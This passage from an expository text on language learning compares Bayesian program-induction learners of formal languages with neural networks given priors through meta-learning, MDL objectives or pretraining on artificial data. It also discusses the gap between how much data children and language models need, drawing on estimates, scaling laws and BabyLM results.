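The Bayesian learner for handwriting had a prior over ways of drawing, so it could learn characters and little else. Yang and Piantadosi (2022), in *One model for the learning of language*, gave a Bayesian learner a much more general prior, over computer programs, and tested it on artificial languages. It often learned a language from fewer than ten strings. Other researchers have since used the same languages to test whether training can give a neural network such a prior, and they disagree.

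### Two small languages

A formal language is a set of strings that follow an exact rule. The language (ab)^n contains ab, abab, ababab and so on. The language a^n b^n contains strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb.

The two rules need different kinds of memory. To check a string against (ab)^n, you only have to remember the previous symbol. To check one against a^n b^n, you have to count the a's, and no fixed amount of memory is enough because n has no upper limit. Computer scientists call a language regular if a device with a fixed amount of memory can check it, so (ab)^n is regular and a^n b^n is not.

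Both patterns have rough parallels in English. Yang and Piantadosi compare (ab)^n to lists such as "two boats, three accordions", where each number word needs a noun, and a^n b^n to the way every "if" needs a "then".

The learner sees only strings that belong to the language, sampled at random. For a^n b^n, the sampling process stops adding pairs with probability 1/3 at each step, so a third of the strings are ab and two ninths are aabb.

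### Programs that generate strings

Each of Yang and Piantadosi's hypotheses is a program that outputs a random string. They built the programs from a short list of general operations, or primitives, such as joining two strings, taking the first symbol of a string, flipping a weighted coin and calling a program from inside itself. One program for a^n b^n amounts to three steps:

1. Write an a.
2. With probability 2/3, run the whole program again at this point.
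3. Write a b.

If the program calls itself once, the inner run writes ab between the outer a and b, which gives aabb. A program for (ab)^n is about as short, since the only difference is that it calls itself after writing the b instead of before.

A program's prior is the probability of assembling it by choosing primitives at random. Each additional primitive multiplies this probability by a number below one, so long programs have low priors.

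The likelihood gives partial credit to partly correct programs. Suppose the data are ab, aab and aaab, and a candidate program outputs only a's. If an exact match were required, its likelihood would be zero, the same as for a program that outputs nonsense. Yang and Piantadosi therefore assume that noise may delete symbols from the end of a string and add others. The noise then has to add only one b to each string, so the candidate's likelihood is low but not zero. A search can improve such a program step by step, whereas partly correct parity rules get no such credit.

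The learner can't check infinitely many programs, so it searches at random. It repeatedly changes part of a program, preferring changes that raise the posterior probability but sometimes accepting a worse program to avoid getting stuck. Several searches run in parallel and exchange programs, and some accept worse programs more readily than others. The learner keeps the 500 best programs from each search and weights them by posterior probability.

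### Why so few strings are enough

Strings, like images of characters, can carry far more information than yes-or-no labels. For example, a string of n a's followed by n b's is 6^n times as probable under the program for a^n b^n as under one that outputs any string of a's and b's, choosing each symbol at random and stopping after each with probability 1/3. Together, the strings ab, aabb and aaabbb are 6^6, or about 47,000, times as probable under the first program. This is more than 15 bits of evidence, while three labels could supply at most three bits.

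The prior matters most when several languages fit the data. The strings a, aa and aaa fit both a^n, which has no longest string, and a finite language that contains only those three. If the finite language's program outputs its three strings equally often, the data have a probability of (1/3)³ = 1/27. If the program for a^n stops after each a with probability 1/3, the data have a probability of 1/3 × 2/9 × 4/27 = 8/729. The size principle therefore favors the finite language, but only by about 3.4 to 1. The finite language's program is longer, because it has to list the strings or count to three, while the program for a^n needs only a loop. Under Yang and Piantadosi's prior, this difference in length outweighs the difference in likelihood, and the learner chooses a^n.

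More data can reverse that choice. If only these three strings keep appearing, equally often, each new string multiplies the odds of the finite language by 1.5 on average. A finite program with a prior 1,000 times lower would catch up after about 17 strings.

Yang and Piantadosi tested the learner on 56 formal languages, with 1 to 100,000 strings from each. Their score has two parts. Precision is the share of the learner's 25 most probable strings that belong to the language, and recall is the share of the language's 25 most common strings that the learner can produce. The F-score combines them as

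F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and equals 1 when both are perfect. In most cases the learner succeeded with fewer than ten strings. On a^n b^n c^n it had a nearly perfect score after about ten, while a learner that only memorised strings needed around 100,000. The memoriser is so slow because the 25th most common string comes up only about once in 50,000 draws.

The learner did worse on languages that its primitives cannot describe briefly. It had difficulty with strings with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in any order, and it never learned the language in which a string is repeated as many times as it has symbols. It needed a few hundred strings to learn a close approximation of a small English-like grammar with adjectives, prepositions and embedded clauses.

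Yang and Piantadosi argue that infinitely many programs are not a lot to build into a learner, because the full set takes very little information to describe, much less than a typical member of it. That is fair, but which languages have short programs still depends on the primitives. One primitive, for example, inserts a string into the middle of another, which suits nested patterns well.

### A simple model with a good score

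Kodner, Caplan and Yang, in *Another model not for the learning of language*, object to how Yang and Piantadosi scored their learner. They ran a trigram model, which predicts each symbol from the two before it, on a second group of languages from the original paper, mostly taken from earlier research on language learning. It scored well on several of these, although linguists have known since the 1950s that such models are inadequate for human language. The trigram model beat the Bayesian learner on some, including a 35-sentence fragment of English that the Bayesian learner failed to master after seven days. They also object that Yang and Piantadosi tested the learner on its own training strings, and only on the 25 most probable ones.

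Piantadosi and Yang (2022), in *Reply to Kodner et al.*, point out that all the languages in this test were regular (finite-state) and that a trigram model can represent them. On non-regular languages, the same score correctly shows that the trigram model fails. In a^n b^n, for example, a model that uses only the last two symbols has no record of how many a's came before two b's, so it can't determine when to stop.

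The reply addresses the trigram result but not the complaint that 25 strings are too few. This is a minor problem for the Bayesian learner, because anyone can read its best program for a^n b^n and see that it is right for every n. A neural network has no such program to read, so the limits of the score matter more for networks.

### Moving the prior into starting weights

McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried to give a network a similar prior through its starting weights. Using the same method as Marinescu and colleagues, they sampled many languages from a written prior, used meta-learning on them to find good starting weights, and then trained from those weights on a new language by ordinary gradient descent.

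McCoy and Griffiths couldn't reuse Yang and Piantadosi's prior unchanged for the first stage, because 94.4% of the 10,000 languages they sampled from it contained only one string. This isn't a problem for a Bayesian learner, which uses the prior to compare programs that fit its data, but a network that learns from the samples would rarely encounter an interesting language. McCoy and Griffiths so chose other primitives, including one that repeats a pattern at the end of a string or inside it and one that synchronizes separate parts of a string. Like Yang and Piantadosi's, their prior favours languages with short descriptions.

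For the second stage they used model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Chelsea Finn and colleagues introduced in 2017. MAML has an inner loop and an outer loop. The inner loop copies the current starting weights w and trains the copy on one sampled language, repeating this step for each batch of strings:

w′ ← w′ − α × (gradient of the loss on the practice strings)

Here w′ is the copy, which begins equal to w, and α is the step size. The outer loop then measures how well the trained copy predicts other strings from the same language, and adjusts the original weights:

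w ← w − γ × (gradient, with respect to w, of the trained copy's loss on the test strings)

The outer loop updates the starting weights with its own step size, γ. The procedure then discards the copy and moves on to another language. The outer gradient is computed through all the inner steps, so it measures how a small change in the starting weights would have changed the result of training. MAML therefore optimizes for starting weights that perform well after a little training, even if they perform badly without any.

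The network was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a string one symbol at a time and carries a set of numbers forward as its memory. It had to predict each next symbol, including an end-of-string marker. McCoy and Griffiths ran MAML on 25,000 languages. Each inner loop used 1 to 20 batches of ten strings, and they summed the test losses measured after each batch, so the starting weights had to work after very little training as well as after more.

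This preparation used about 2.6 million practice strings, plus 1,000 test strings for each language. A computer generates all the strings, which requires computation but no data collection.

The two loops are important. When McCoy and Griffiths instead pooled the strings from all 25,000 languages and trained the network on them in the ordinary way, it did substantially worse on new languages. Transformers benefited less from MAML than LSTMs did.

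### The test on 56 languages

McCoy and Griffiths kept Yang and Piantadosi's 56 languages out of the meta-learning stage and then trained the network on 1 to 10,000 strings from each. A standard network of the same design needed about ten times as many strings as the Bayesian learner to reach a given F-score. The prior-trained network came close to the Bayesian learner's performance. The two networks differed only in their starting weights, so those weights must account for the improvement.

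The Bayesian learner and the prior-trained network had slightly different priors because each used its own primitives. McCoy and Griffiths tried their primitives in Yang and Piantadosi's software, but the software performed worse with them than with its original ones, so they compared each learner at its best.

The network also learned much faster, taking between 10 milliseconds and 5 minutes per language, while the Bayesian learner took between 1 minute and 7 days. These figures somewhat exaggerate the difference. Yang and Piantadosi chose the Bayesian learner's running times in advance and divided each one among 15 training set sizes, so a single search ran for at most about 11 hours. The network's times also exclude meta-learning, although this only has to be done once for any number of new languages.

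Because the network is fast, McCoy and Griffiths could also train it on millions of words of English, which would be impractical for the Bayesian learner. The comment *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?* disputes what they conclude from the English training.

Repeating the meta-learning with one primitive removed at a time tested whether the network had acquired the intended prior. Without the repetition primitive, the network needed more strings to learn eight languages that require it. On eight languages that require both repetition and synchronised parts, removing either primitive made the network substantially worse. These results show that the languages used in meta-learning affect which languages the network learns quickly.

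### A prior or a counter?

This test doesn't establish how the practice helps. Training without repetition also doesn't push a network to develop a counter, a number in its memory that rises with each *a* and falls with each *b*. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, argue that meta-learning gives the network useful mechanisms like this one rather than copying the prior's probabilities.

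In one experiment, Goodale and colleagues created 5,000 languages with descriptions from 0 to 100 bits long. They trained some networks mostly on languages with short descriptions and others mostly on languages with longer ones. If meta-learning copied the prior, the second group should have been worse at learning simple languages. They found no real difference between the two groups, although all of these networks did much better than a standard network.

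In another experiment, each network practised on a single language. The researchers changed which symbols stood for a, b and so on in every episode, so the network had to learn the language afresh each time. Of the nine languages used, three were regular, and three were context-free, a class that includes a^n b^n and requires a memory that can grow. The other three were context-sensitive, like a^n b^n c^n, and required a still more powerful device.

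Networks that had practised on one context-free or context-sensitive language learned the other languages at least as well as networks that had practised on 5,000. Practice on a single regular language gave no consistent benefit. A Bayesian learner that put its whole prior on one language could not learn any other, so the networks' success after practising on one context-free or context-sensitive language is strong evidence that MAML does something other than copy the sampled probabilities.

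Goodale and colleagues suspect that the LSTMs use counters. Earlier work had shown that LSTMs can count without limit but gated recurrent units (GRUs), a related design, cannot, and GRUs gained nothing from the same practice. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not look inside the networks for a counter. Their single-language training may also have encouraged counting directly, because the inner loop used strings of length 1 to 10 and the outer loop tested the network on lengths 11 to 20. McCoy and Griffiths, by contrast, drew practice and test strings from the same distribution.

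A network that starts with a counter has an inductive bias that is useful for languages like a^n b^n. The stronger claim that this bias reproduces the prior the designer wrote down seems wrong. The number-game network of Lake and colleagues did match its Bayesian model almost exactly, but they trained it to predict from examples in its input, not with MAML.

### When starting weights act as a prior

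McCoy and Griffiths based their choice of MAML partly on a theoretical result. In *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018) start from a model in which each task has its own weights, drawn from a prior shared by all tasks. A learner can estimate this prior by choosing the one that makes the data from many tasks most probable. Calculating that probability exactly would require averaging over every possible set of weights for each task. MAML approximates this average by using only the set of weights that its inner loop reaches.

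A few steps of gradient descent can act like Bayes' rule because they leave the weights near their starting point. For linear regression, in which the prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs, Grant and colleagues make this exact. If the loss is the squared error, k steps from the starting weights w₀ lead to the weights w that minimise

‖y − Xw‖² + (w − w₀)ᵀ Q⁻¹ (w − w₀)

The first term is the squared difference between the correct outputs y and the predictions Xw, where X holds the inputs. The second penalises moving away from w₀. Minimising the sum gives the most probable weights under a bell-shaped prior centred on w₀, if the noise in the outputs is also bell-shaped. The matrix Q describes the prior's width and depends on the inputs, the step size and the number of steps.

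Suppose a model has one weight, and each training step moves it a tenth of the remaining distance to the value that fits the data best. After 5 steps the weight has covered 41% of the distance, the same as under a prior whose variance is about 0.7 times that of the noise in the data. After 50 steps it has covered 99.5%, which corresponds to a prior variance about 190 times that of the noise. Longer training therefore weakens the prior until it has almost no effect.

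The exact result holds only under these assumptions, and McCoy and Griffiths's network meets none of them. It isn't linear, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to each next symbol. Grant and colleagues can still interpret a nonlinear network's starting weights and early stopping as an implicit prior. But the weights after a few steps may not be the most probable ones under that prior, and the prior may not resemble the one the tasks were drawn from.

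Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in their *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, use these limits to argue that McCoy and Griffiths did not transfer a prior at all. A Bayesian learner weighs the prior against the data throughout learning, whereas the network just starts from a favourable point. After that, its loss depends only on the data, so nothing in the objective stops it from moving to a worse rule.

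McCoy and Griffiths trained the network for only 6 passes over a set of 10 strings, or 15 passes over a set of 100. Well and colleagues extended training to 55 passes and tested the network on a million strings from each of the 56 languages. The loss on the training strings kept falling while the loss on the test strings gradually rose. Two other training schedules gave similar results.

The problem was most visible in languages with a wide variety of strings. One such language contains every string that starts with a and ends with b. Its test set contained 13,717 different strings, and only 6 of them were among the 10 training strings. By contrast, in the language of strings of a's whose length is a power of two, 96% of the test strings were a or aa, so a network could do well by memorizing them.

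Overfitting after long training doesn't by itself refute the account by Grant and colleagues, since the prior's influence also fades with training in the linear case. But it does show a practical difference from a Bayesian learner, which gets closer to its posterior the more it searches. More training takes the network further from its prior, so someone has to decide when to stop, and MAML does not supply a rule for that.

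### Strings longer than those in training

Well and colleagues also return to the question of the 25 strings. They trained the prior-trained network on a^n b^n and checked, for every n up to 1,000, whether it predicted the end of the string at the right place and nowhere else.

| Training strings | Longest n in training | F-score on 25 strings | Largest n with the end in the right place |
|---|---|---|---|
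| 10 | 4 | 0.68 | 51 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.84 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 1 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 1 | 42 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 1 | 45 |

With 1,000 strings the network has a perfect F-score but places the end correctly only up to n = 38. Beyond that it predicts the end too early, by a growing margin. The Bayesian learner's program has no such limit. LSTMs can count, so the network's design doesn't explain the failure.

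The same table shows that the network did much more than memorise, although Well and colleagues say that the F-score rewards overfitting. The network got all 25 strings right after seeing at most 16 of them. A learner that only memorised those 16 would have had an F-score of 0.78. After 10 strings, none longer than n = 4, the network could already end strings correctly up to n = 51. The starting weights evidently contain something close to a counter, as Goodale and colleagues would predict. More training data did not make the network much more accurate, and the range over which it ended strings correctly was shorter after 1,000 strings than after 10.

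A user who only wanted to predict typical strings would almost never notice this failure, because n exceeds 38 in only about one in five million strings from the training distribution. But it matters a great deal when judging whether the network has learned the rule.

The network's predictions are also imperfect on ordinary strings. After 1,000 strings, its average loss per symbol was 0.306, about 12% above the lowest possible value of 0.273. This average weights strings by how common they are, so very long strings contribute almost nothing to the gap.

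Well and colleagues don't report the same test for a standard network, so their results can't show how much prior-training improved the prior-trained network's counting. The results also don't affect the difference between the two networks on the 56 languages, because McCoy and Griffiths scored both in the same way. But the results do undermine the conclusion that the prior-trained network generalises like the Bayesian learner. McCoy and Griffiths gave feedback on an earlier version of the comment but do not seem to have published a reply.

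### Putting the prior in the objective

A more direct approach is to make the prior part of what the network minimises. The minimum description length (MDL) principle does this by choosing the hypothesis with the smallest total of

|H| + |D:H|

where |H| is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis, and |D:H| is the number needed to encode the data with its help. The second term is −log₂ P(D | h), which is the network's usual loss. If the prior of a hypothesis is 2^(−|H|), minimising the total is the same as finding the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability.

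Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, found that the correct network for a^n b^n is an optimum of the MDL objective but not of the usual objectives, even with L1 or L2 penalties, early stopping or other common precautions.

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, extended this to six languages. They describe a network by listing its units and connections, and write every weight as a fraction. A weight of 1/10 has a short code, while 0.02234, which is 1117/50,000, has a long one. L1 and L2 regularization would penalize 0.02234 less because it is smaller. A network could store a whole training set in the digits of one weight, and only the MDL objective would penalize all of that information.

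For each language, they started with a network that solved it perfectly and let a search change it. The table shows how far the final network's loss on test strings was above the theoretical optimum.

| Language | MDL | L1 penalty | L2 penalty | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a^n b^n | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| Nested brackets of two kinds | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| Nested sums | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
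| Small fragment of English | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

The negative figure is possible because the test set is finite. On a^n b^n, the correct network takes 139 bits to describe, and encoding the training strings with it takes another 1,532. The search without a penalty found a network that encoded the training strings in 44 fewer bits but took 430 bits to describe, so it was clearly worse by the MDL objective.

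The advantage was smaller when the search could change only the network's weights, not its layout. On a^n b^n, all four methods then came within 0.2% of the optimum. More importantly, every search started from a correct network. The experiments therefore show that searches using the MDL objective keep a correct network where searches using other objectives often lose it, but not that a learner could find that network from ten strings.

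A network that minimises the MDL objective is hard to find because the length of a network's description changes in jumps, which leaves no gradient to follow. Abudy and colleagues instead used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the better ones. An earlier attempt to learn nested brackets of two kinds from scratch in this way failed because the search was too limited. The MDL objective restores an explicit prior, but it also brings back the slow search that made the Bayesian learner hard to scale up. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that transformers have description-length objectives whose minimum gives the best possible compression of any data set, up to a constant, as computing resources grow. It also reports that these objectives are difficult to optimise.

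## English learned from as many words as a child hears

Searching for short programs or short network descriptions becomes too slow long before the data are large enough to cover a natural language. The systems that handle English well are neural networks, which learn it from far more text than any person encounters. Researchers disagree about how much of this difference in data comes from what people and networks start with.

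### How large the gap is

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) estimates that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour. At that rate, a person takes in about 200 million words during the roughly 100,000 waking hours before age 18. The most capable language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the number of words a person takes in by 18, and 200 trillion is a million times that number.

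The human figure may be too high for small children, and a lower one would widen the gap. Recordings by Gilkerson and colleagues (2017) suggest that children hear a few million adult words a year, while Patel's rate gives nearly 12 million.

A bigger problem is that Patel's comparison doesn't hold performance fixed, as a comparison of sample efficiency should. A leading model can answer questions about law, medicine and programming in many languages, which no one person's 200 million words cover. Some of the trillions of tokens go toward this breadth, so the ratio overstates how much worse networks are at learning English. But breadth can't explain the whole gap. Patel points out that AI companies also pay hundreds of human experts to produce examples for each narrow skill, such as turning old documents into polished Word files.

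Patel considers whether evolution, the senses or the size of the brain might make the gap less surprising, and rejects all three explanations. The opposing argument is that he compares a learner with a rich prior to one that starts from random weights. A child inherits useful expectations and understands a good deal about objects and people before learning to talk. The brain also has more connections than a model has weights, and people may learn partly from imagined experience, as some game-playing systems do. On this view, known methods could close most of the gap, usually by using more computation.

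### What a genome could hold

If evolution is a kind of pre-training, its results have to fit in the genome. Patel puts the human genome at 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while the largest models take up terabytes. He concludes that people can't inherit anything like a trained model's parameters.

The genome is smaller than that, at 0.75 gigabytes, because each of its three billion letters is one of four and so carries 2 bits. The smaller size strengthens Patel's conclusion about inherited parameters, but a prior doesn't have to be a list of parameters. Yang and Piantadosi's prior over programs, for instance, takes very little information to describe.

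The genome's 0.75 gigabytes is also a lot compared with the information in the speech people hear. After training on parents' speech to children, McCoy and Griffiths' networks had an average uncertainty of about 4.3 bits per word. At that rate, 200 million words carry 860 million bits, or about 0.1 gigabytes, which is about a seventh of what the genome can hold. Most of the genome must serve other purposes, but if only 1% of its capacity concerned language, that would still be 60 million bits. A learner without them would need 14 million words to make up the difference, even if it got 4.3 useful bits from every word. A real learner would need many more, because most of the information in a sentence is about what the speaker is saying rather than the rules of English.

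This calculation only shows what the genome could hold, and nobody knows how much of it bears on language. Still, the genome is too small to hold inherited parameters, but its size doesn't rule out a strong inherited prior. Patel partly accepts this, suggesting that evolution found good settings for learning and good loss functions, which are both forms of inductive bias.

His other argument about evolution is harder to answer. If trillions of tokens only make up for a model's lack of evolution, it should need that much data only once. After pre-training, it should learn a new skill with about as little teaching as an educated adult, who doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language.

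Pre-trained models sometimes learn from very little data. They can often use an unfamiliar notation after one example, or an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its documentation. But this is in-context learning, which leaves the weights unchanged. Pre-training evidently supplies a useful prior, but models seem to need much more data to turn new experience into a lasting skill.

The speed at which people learn to drive is also hard to explain by experience alone. By Patel's figures, a teenager with 16 years of general experience learns to drive in about 20 hours. Nobody has given a known learning algorithm a comparable amount of experience and then taught it to drive as quickly, though this should be possible if experience were enough. That is some evidence that known algorithms are missing something, but a model big enough to benefit might not fit on a car's computer, so developers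 have had little reason to try.

### What the senses add

People also see, hear and touch things, and Patel estimates that counting this experience would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. The total may be larger still when measured in bits. Koch and colleagues (2006) estimated from recordings of guinea-pig retinas that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. That comes to about 2 × 10¹⁵ bits over a 12-year-old's waking hours since birth. A text collection of 40 trillion tokens, at 4 bits each, contains less than a tenth as much.

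Patel replies that blind and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else. This is strong evidence that the volume of sensory data doesn't matter much, since most of it comes through vision, which blind people lack.

The fact that blind children and deaf children learn language is weaker evidence that the senses contribute nothing. A blind child hears the word "cup" while holding one, and a deaf child sees the cup. The connection between words and things may be what helps, and several senses can provide it, possibly without much data. People who are both deaf and blind still have touch and movement, whereas a model trained only on text has no such connection. Patel also says that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words, but he gives no figure, and a child who grows up among signers gets language all day.

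### What a larger model could save

Larger models learn more from each token. Patel estimates that the brain has 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and that a leading model has about 5 trillion parameters. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, which nobody has established, the brain is 20 times larger than the model.

How much data would extra size save? In 2022, DeepMind researchers trained language models of many sizes, including one called Chinchilla, and fitted a formula for the average loss per token:

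loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become, and A, B, a and b are fitted constants, with a ≈ 0.34 and b ≈ 0.28. The second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from having too little data.

1. Training takes an amount of computation proportional to N × D. For a fixed amount, the loss is lowest when a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b, so at that point the parameter term is b/a times the data term. A model that meets this condition is compute-optimal.
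2. With unlimited parameters, the parameter term disappears. The data term can then grow to 1 + b/a times its old size without raising the total loss.
3. The data term is proportional to 1/D^b, so D can fall by a factor of (1 + b/a)^(1/b). With the Chinchilla exponents, this is about 8.5.

Patel rounds the result to 10 and says that other constants would not change its nature, which is nearly right. With a at 0.34, the factor stays below e^(1/a), or about 19, for any positive b. It could reach 1,000 only if a were below 0.145. A model only 20 times larger, like the brain in Patel's comparison, would cut the data needed by a factor of about 4.5.

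The amount of data saved by adding parameters depends more on the model's starting point than on the constants. Companies often train a model on many more tokens than would be compute-optimal for its size, because a small model is cheaper to run, and such a model has more to gain from extra parameters. Unlimited parameters would cut the data it needs by a factor of 29 if it was trained on 10 times the compute-optimal number of tokens, and by a factor of 140 if it was trained on 100 times that number. Size could therefore explain more of the gap than Patel allows, though still far less than a factor of 50,000.

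The calculation also assumes that the two shortages contribute to the loss separately, even at sizes nobody has tried, and that the model is trained on new text throughout. Repeating the same text up to four times lowers the loss almost as much as training on an equal amount of new text, so a model can need less new text without any change in size. Finally, the formula describes one family of networks and one way of training them. It can't establish Patel's inference that people are on a different curve, but it does make size alone a poor explanation for how little text people need.

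### English after artificial languages

McCoy and Griffiths' English experiment is a more direct test of a prior. Their standard and prior-trained networks, which again differed only in their starting weights, trained on 8.5 million words that English-speaking parents had said to their children. At Patel's rate, a child hears that many words in less than a year.

McCoy and Griffiths measured perplexity on sentences they had kept out of the training data. A network with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain about the next word, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words, so lower is better. The standard network reached 19.75 and the prior-trained network 19.67, a tiny difference but a consistent one over 40 runs. Both did far better than a traditional model that predicts each word from the previous four, which scored 24.4.

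Prior-training helped more when there was less text. Networks of several sizes trained on amounts of text ranging from a sixty-fourth of the collection to all of it. With 64 hidden units and one thirty-second of the text, about 266,000 words, prior-training lowered perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2. With the largest network and half the text, it lowered perplexity from 23.4 to 22.7.

These figures give a rough estimate of how much text the prior saves. Training on the full collection instead of half lowered the largest standard network's perplexity from 23.4 to 19.75. If equal percentage increases in text between those points lower perplexity by equal percentages, then starting from half the collection, the standard network would need about 13% more text to match the prior-trained network's 22.7. Starting from the full collection, it would need only about 2% more. On the artificial languages,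 the standard network had needed nearly ten times as many strings to match the prior-trained one.

Small networks gained most from the prior when they had little text, and large networks gained most when they had more. Large networks with very little text gained almost nothing. McCoy and Griffiths suspect that training on English has to adjust the prior before the prior can help. The artificial languages had at most ten symbols, compared with 17,096 different words in the parents' speech, and a larger network has more weights to readjust.

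The prior also affected what the networks learned. One test checked whether they rated "is blue" as a better ending for "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen" than for the same words with "was" after "book". The prior-trained network usually did better than the other network as more phrases were added, which makes sense because the artificial languages it was trained on included repeated patterns. On one of the broader grammar tests, its lead shrank to 73.3% against 73.2% when McCoy and Griffiths removed the items about repetition.

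The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers disputes the conclusion that prior-training explains rapid language learning. In his comment, *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, he accepts that the finding would be important if correct, because it would suggest that networks with something like an innate grammar can model how children learn. But he argues that the simulations don't support the finding. In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) object more specifically that prior-training doesn't make the networks much more data-efficient.

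Both networks learned a lot from the full collection of 8.5 million words, so the learning clearly came mainly from the network and the text. The results on smaller amounts of text and on repeated phrases suggest that the prior also has some effect. McCoy and Griffiths describe the overall gain as slight and expect a prior to matter less as data accumulate.

Bowers and Mitchell also argue that language models lack the particular biases that help children learn language. They review experiments with "impossible" languages, which break rules that all human languages seem to follow. Models learned several of these almost as easily as English, including one with partly reversed sentences. They struggled with languages that shuffled words at random, or in a different fixed order for each sentence length. Other researchers read the same experiments as evidence that the models' biases do resemble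 people's. Bowers and Mitchell's reading seems better, because a general preference for simple rules would also make shuffled languages hard to learn, but would hardly make English easier than an equally simple language that no people speak.

### A hundred million words

The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, gives networks about as much language as a child gets and compares what they learn. Its main track allows 100 million words, and a smaller one allows 10 million. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) gives the limit on total exposure as a billion words in the main track and 100 million in the smaller one, so a network can read its text about ten times. In the main track, a network may process five times as many words as Patel's adult has met, though the text itself is only half as long as what the adult has met.

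*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports on 32 models, which did best on grammar. BLiMP tests grammar by having a model choose between a correct sentence and a nearly identical incorrect one, so guessing would score 50%. Some of the models did about as well on it as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that had trained on trillions of tokens. The call for the 2026 challenge, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), added Dutch and Chinese. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English score on BLiMP in May 2026 was 80.75%. The best Dutch and Chinese models scored 81.70% and 78.60% on similar tests after training on 50 million words.

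The models learned much less about the world. On a test of everyday knowledge called EWoK, most of those in the 2025 challenge scored only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) treats this test as noisy, so small differences in scores mean little, but scores this low still suggest that the models learned little of what it tests. No model matched people or the large Llama model on GLUE, a set of tasks that test understanding of sentences. The gap between people and networks thus depends heavily on the skill, and a network trained on as many words as a child hears comes much closer to people in choosing grammatical sentences than in understanding them.

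Better training methods have reduced the amount of data needed by a surprising amount. Charpentier and colleagues trained a small GPT-2, an early OpenAI design that learns by predicting the next word, and GPT-BERT, the winner in 2024. GPT-BERT also learns to fill in hidden words and has a modified architecture. The table gives their average scores on the language tasks, using the best version of GPT-BERT for each amount of text.

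| Network | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-BERT | 57.3 | 63.0 |

GPT-BERT did better with 10 million words than GPT-2 did with 100 million, so by this measure the changes helped more than a tenfold increase in data. Some of the gain may come from tuning, since Charpentier and colleagues describe their GPT-2 as a naive baseline. But the gain is many times what prior-training achieved with a comparable amount of English, and it required no artificial languages. No entry in the 100-million-word track beat GPT-BERT in 2025.

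Other ideas borrowed from childhood have helped less. Many teams tried a curriculum, which presents easier text first, but changes to the architecture or the training objective usually worked better. Adding pictures has not helped so far, and the only entry in the text-and-image track scored below the organisers' own models. This is weak evidence about whether seeing helps children, because the track supplied ready-made image features that may have held the models back, and half of its words were captions or other text tied to images.

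The models also showed no robust in-context learning. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work in which the parts of a network that support it appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. A large model can learn from one example partly because it developed that ability by training on far more text than a child hears. An obvious way to reduce the amount of English a model needs is to teach it such abilities with data that a computer can easily generate.

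### Brackets before English

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, tried this with strings of brackets, using transformers and no meta-learning. They trained each network to predict the next symbol in one artificial language, then trained it the same way on English web text.

The most useful language had 64 types of bracket. Every opening bracket needs a matching closing one later in the string, but pairs can cross, as in ([{])}. To predict such strings, a network must track several unfinished pairs at once, much as a reader of English has to remember a subject until its verb appears.

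A network with a billion parameters normally reached a certain loss after about 1.6 billion tokens. When it was trained on brackets first, it needed about 33% fewer. In experiments with a smaller network, training on brackets first helped more than training on English text first. Training on random strings first made the later results worse, so the benefit came from structure and not just from extra training.

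But the smaller network did best with about 30 million tokens of brackets before 665 million tokens of English, and its results got worse as Hu and colleagues added more brackets. A strong prior for bracket languages would hold back a Bayesian learner in a similar way.

Attention heads are the parts of a network that let it look back at particular earlier symbols. The heads that a network had developed while training on brackets remained important for its grammar in English. This supports the view of Goodale and colleagues, who had tested it only on artificial languages, that such training gives a network reusable mechanisms.

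Making the artificial data's structure more like that of real language doesn't seem to save more data. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) used artificial data modelled on ideas from linguistics and found an average efficiency gain of 29%, the same as for crossing brackets. Training on this data first didn't improve grammar scores. The network scored 75.5% on BLiMP, compared with 75.8% for one that had skipped the first stage.

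### Cellular automata before English

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used data that does not resemble language. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at once, each according to its own state and its neighbours' states. Lee and colleagues used grids of 12 by 12 cells with ten possible states. For every sequence, they created a new rule, a small neural network with random weights, and recorded how the grid changed. They discarded sequences that a standard compression program could shrink by half or more, because these were too predictable.

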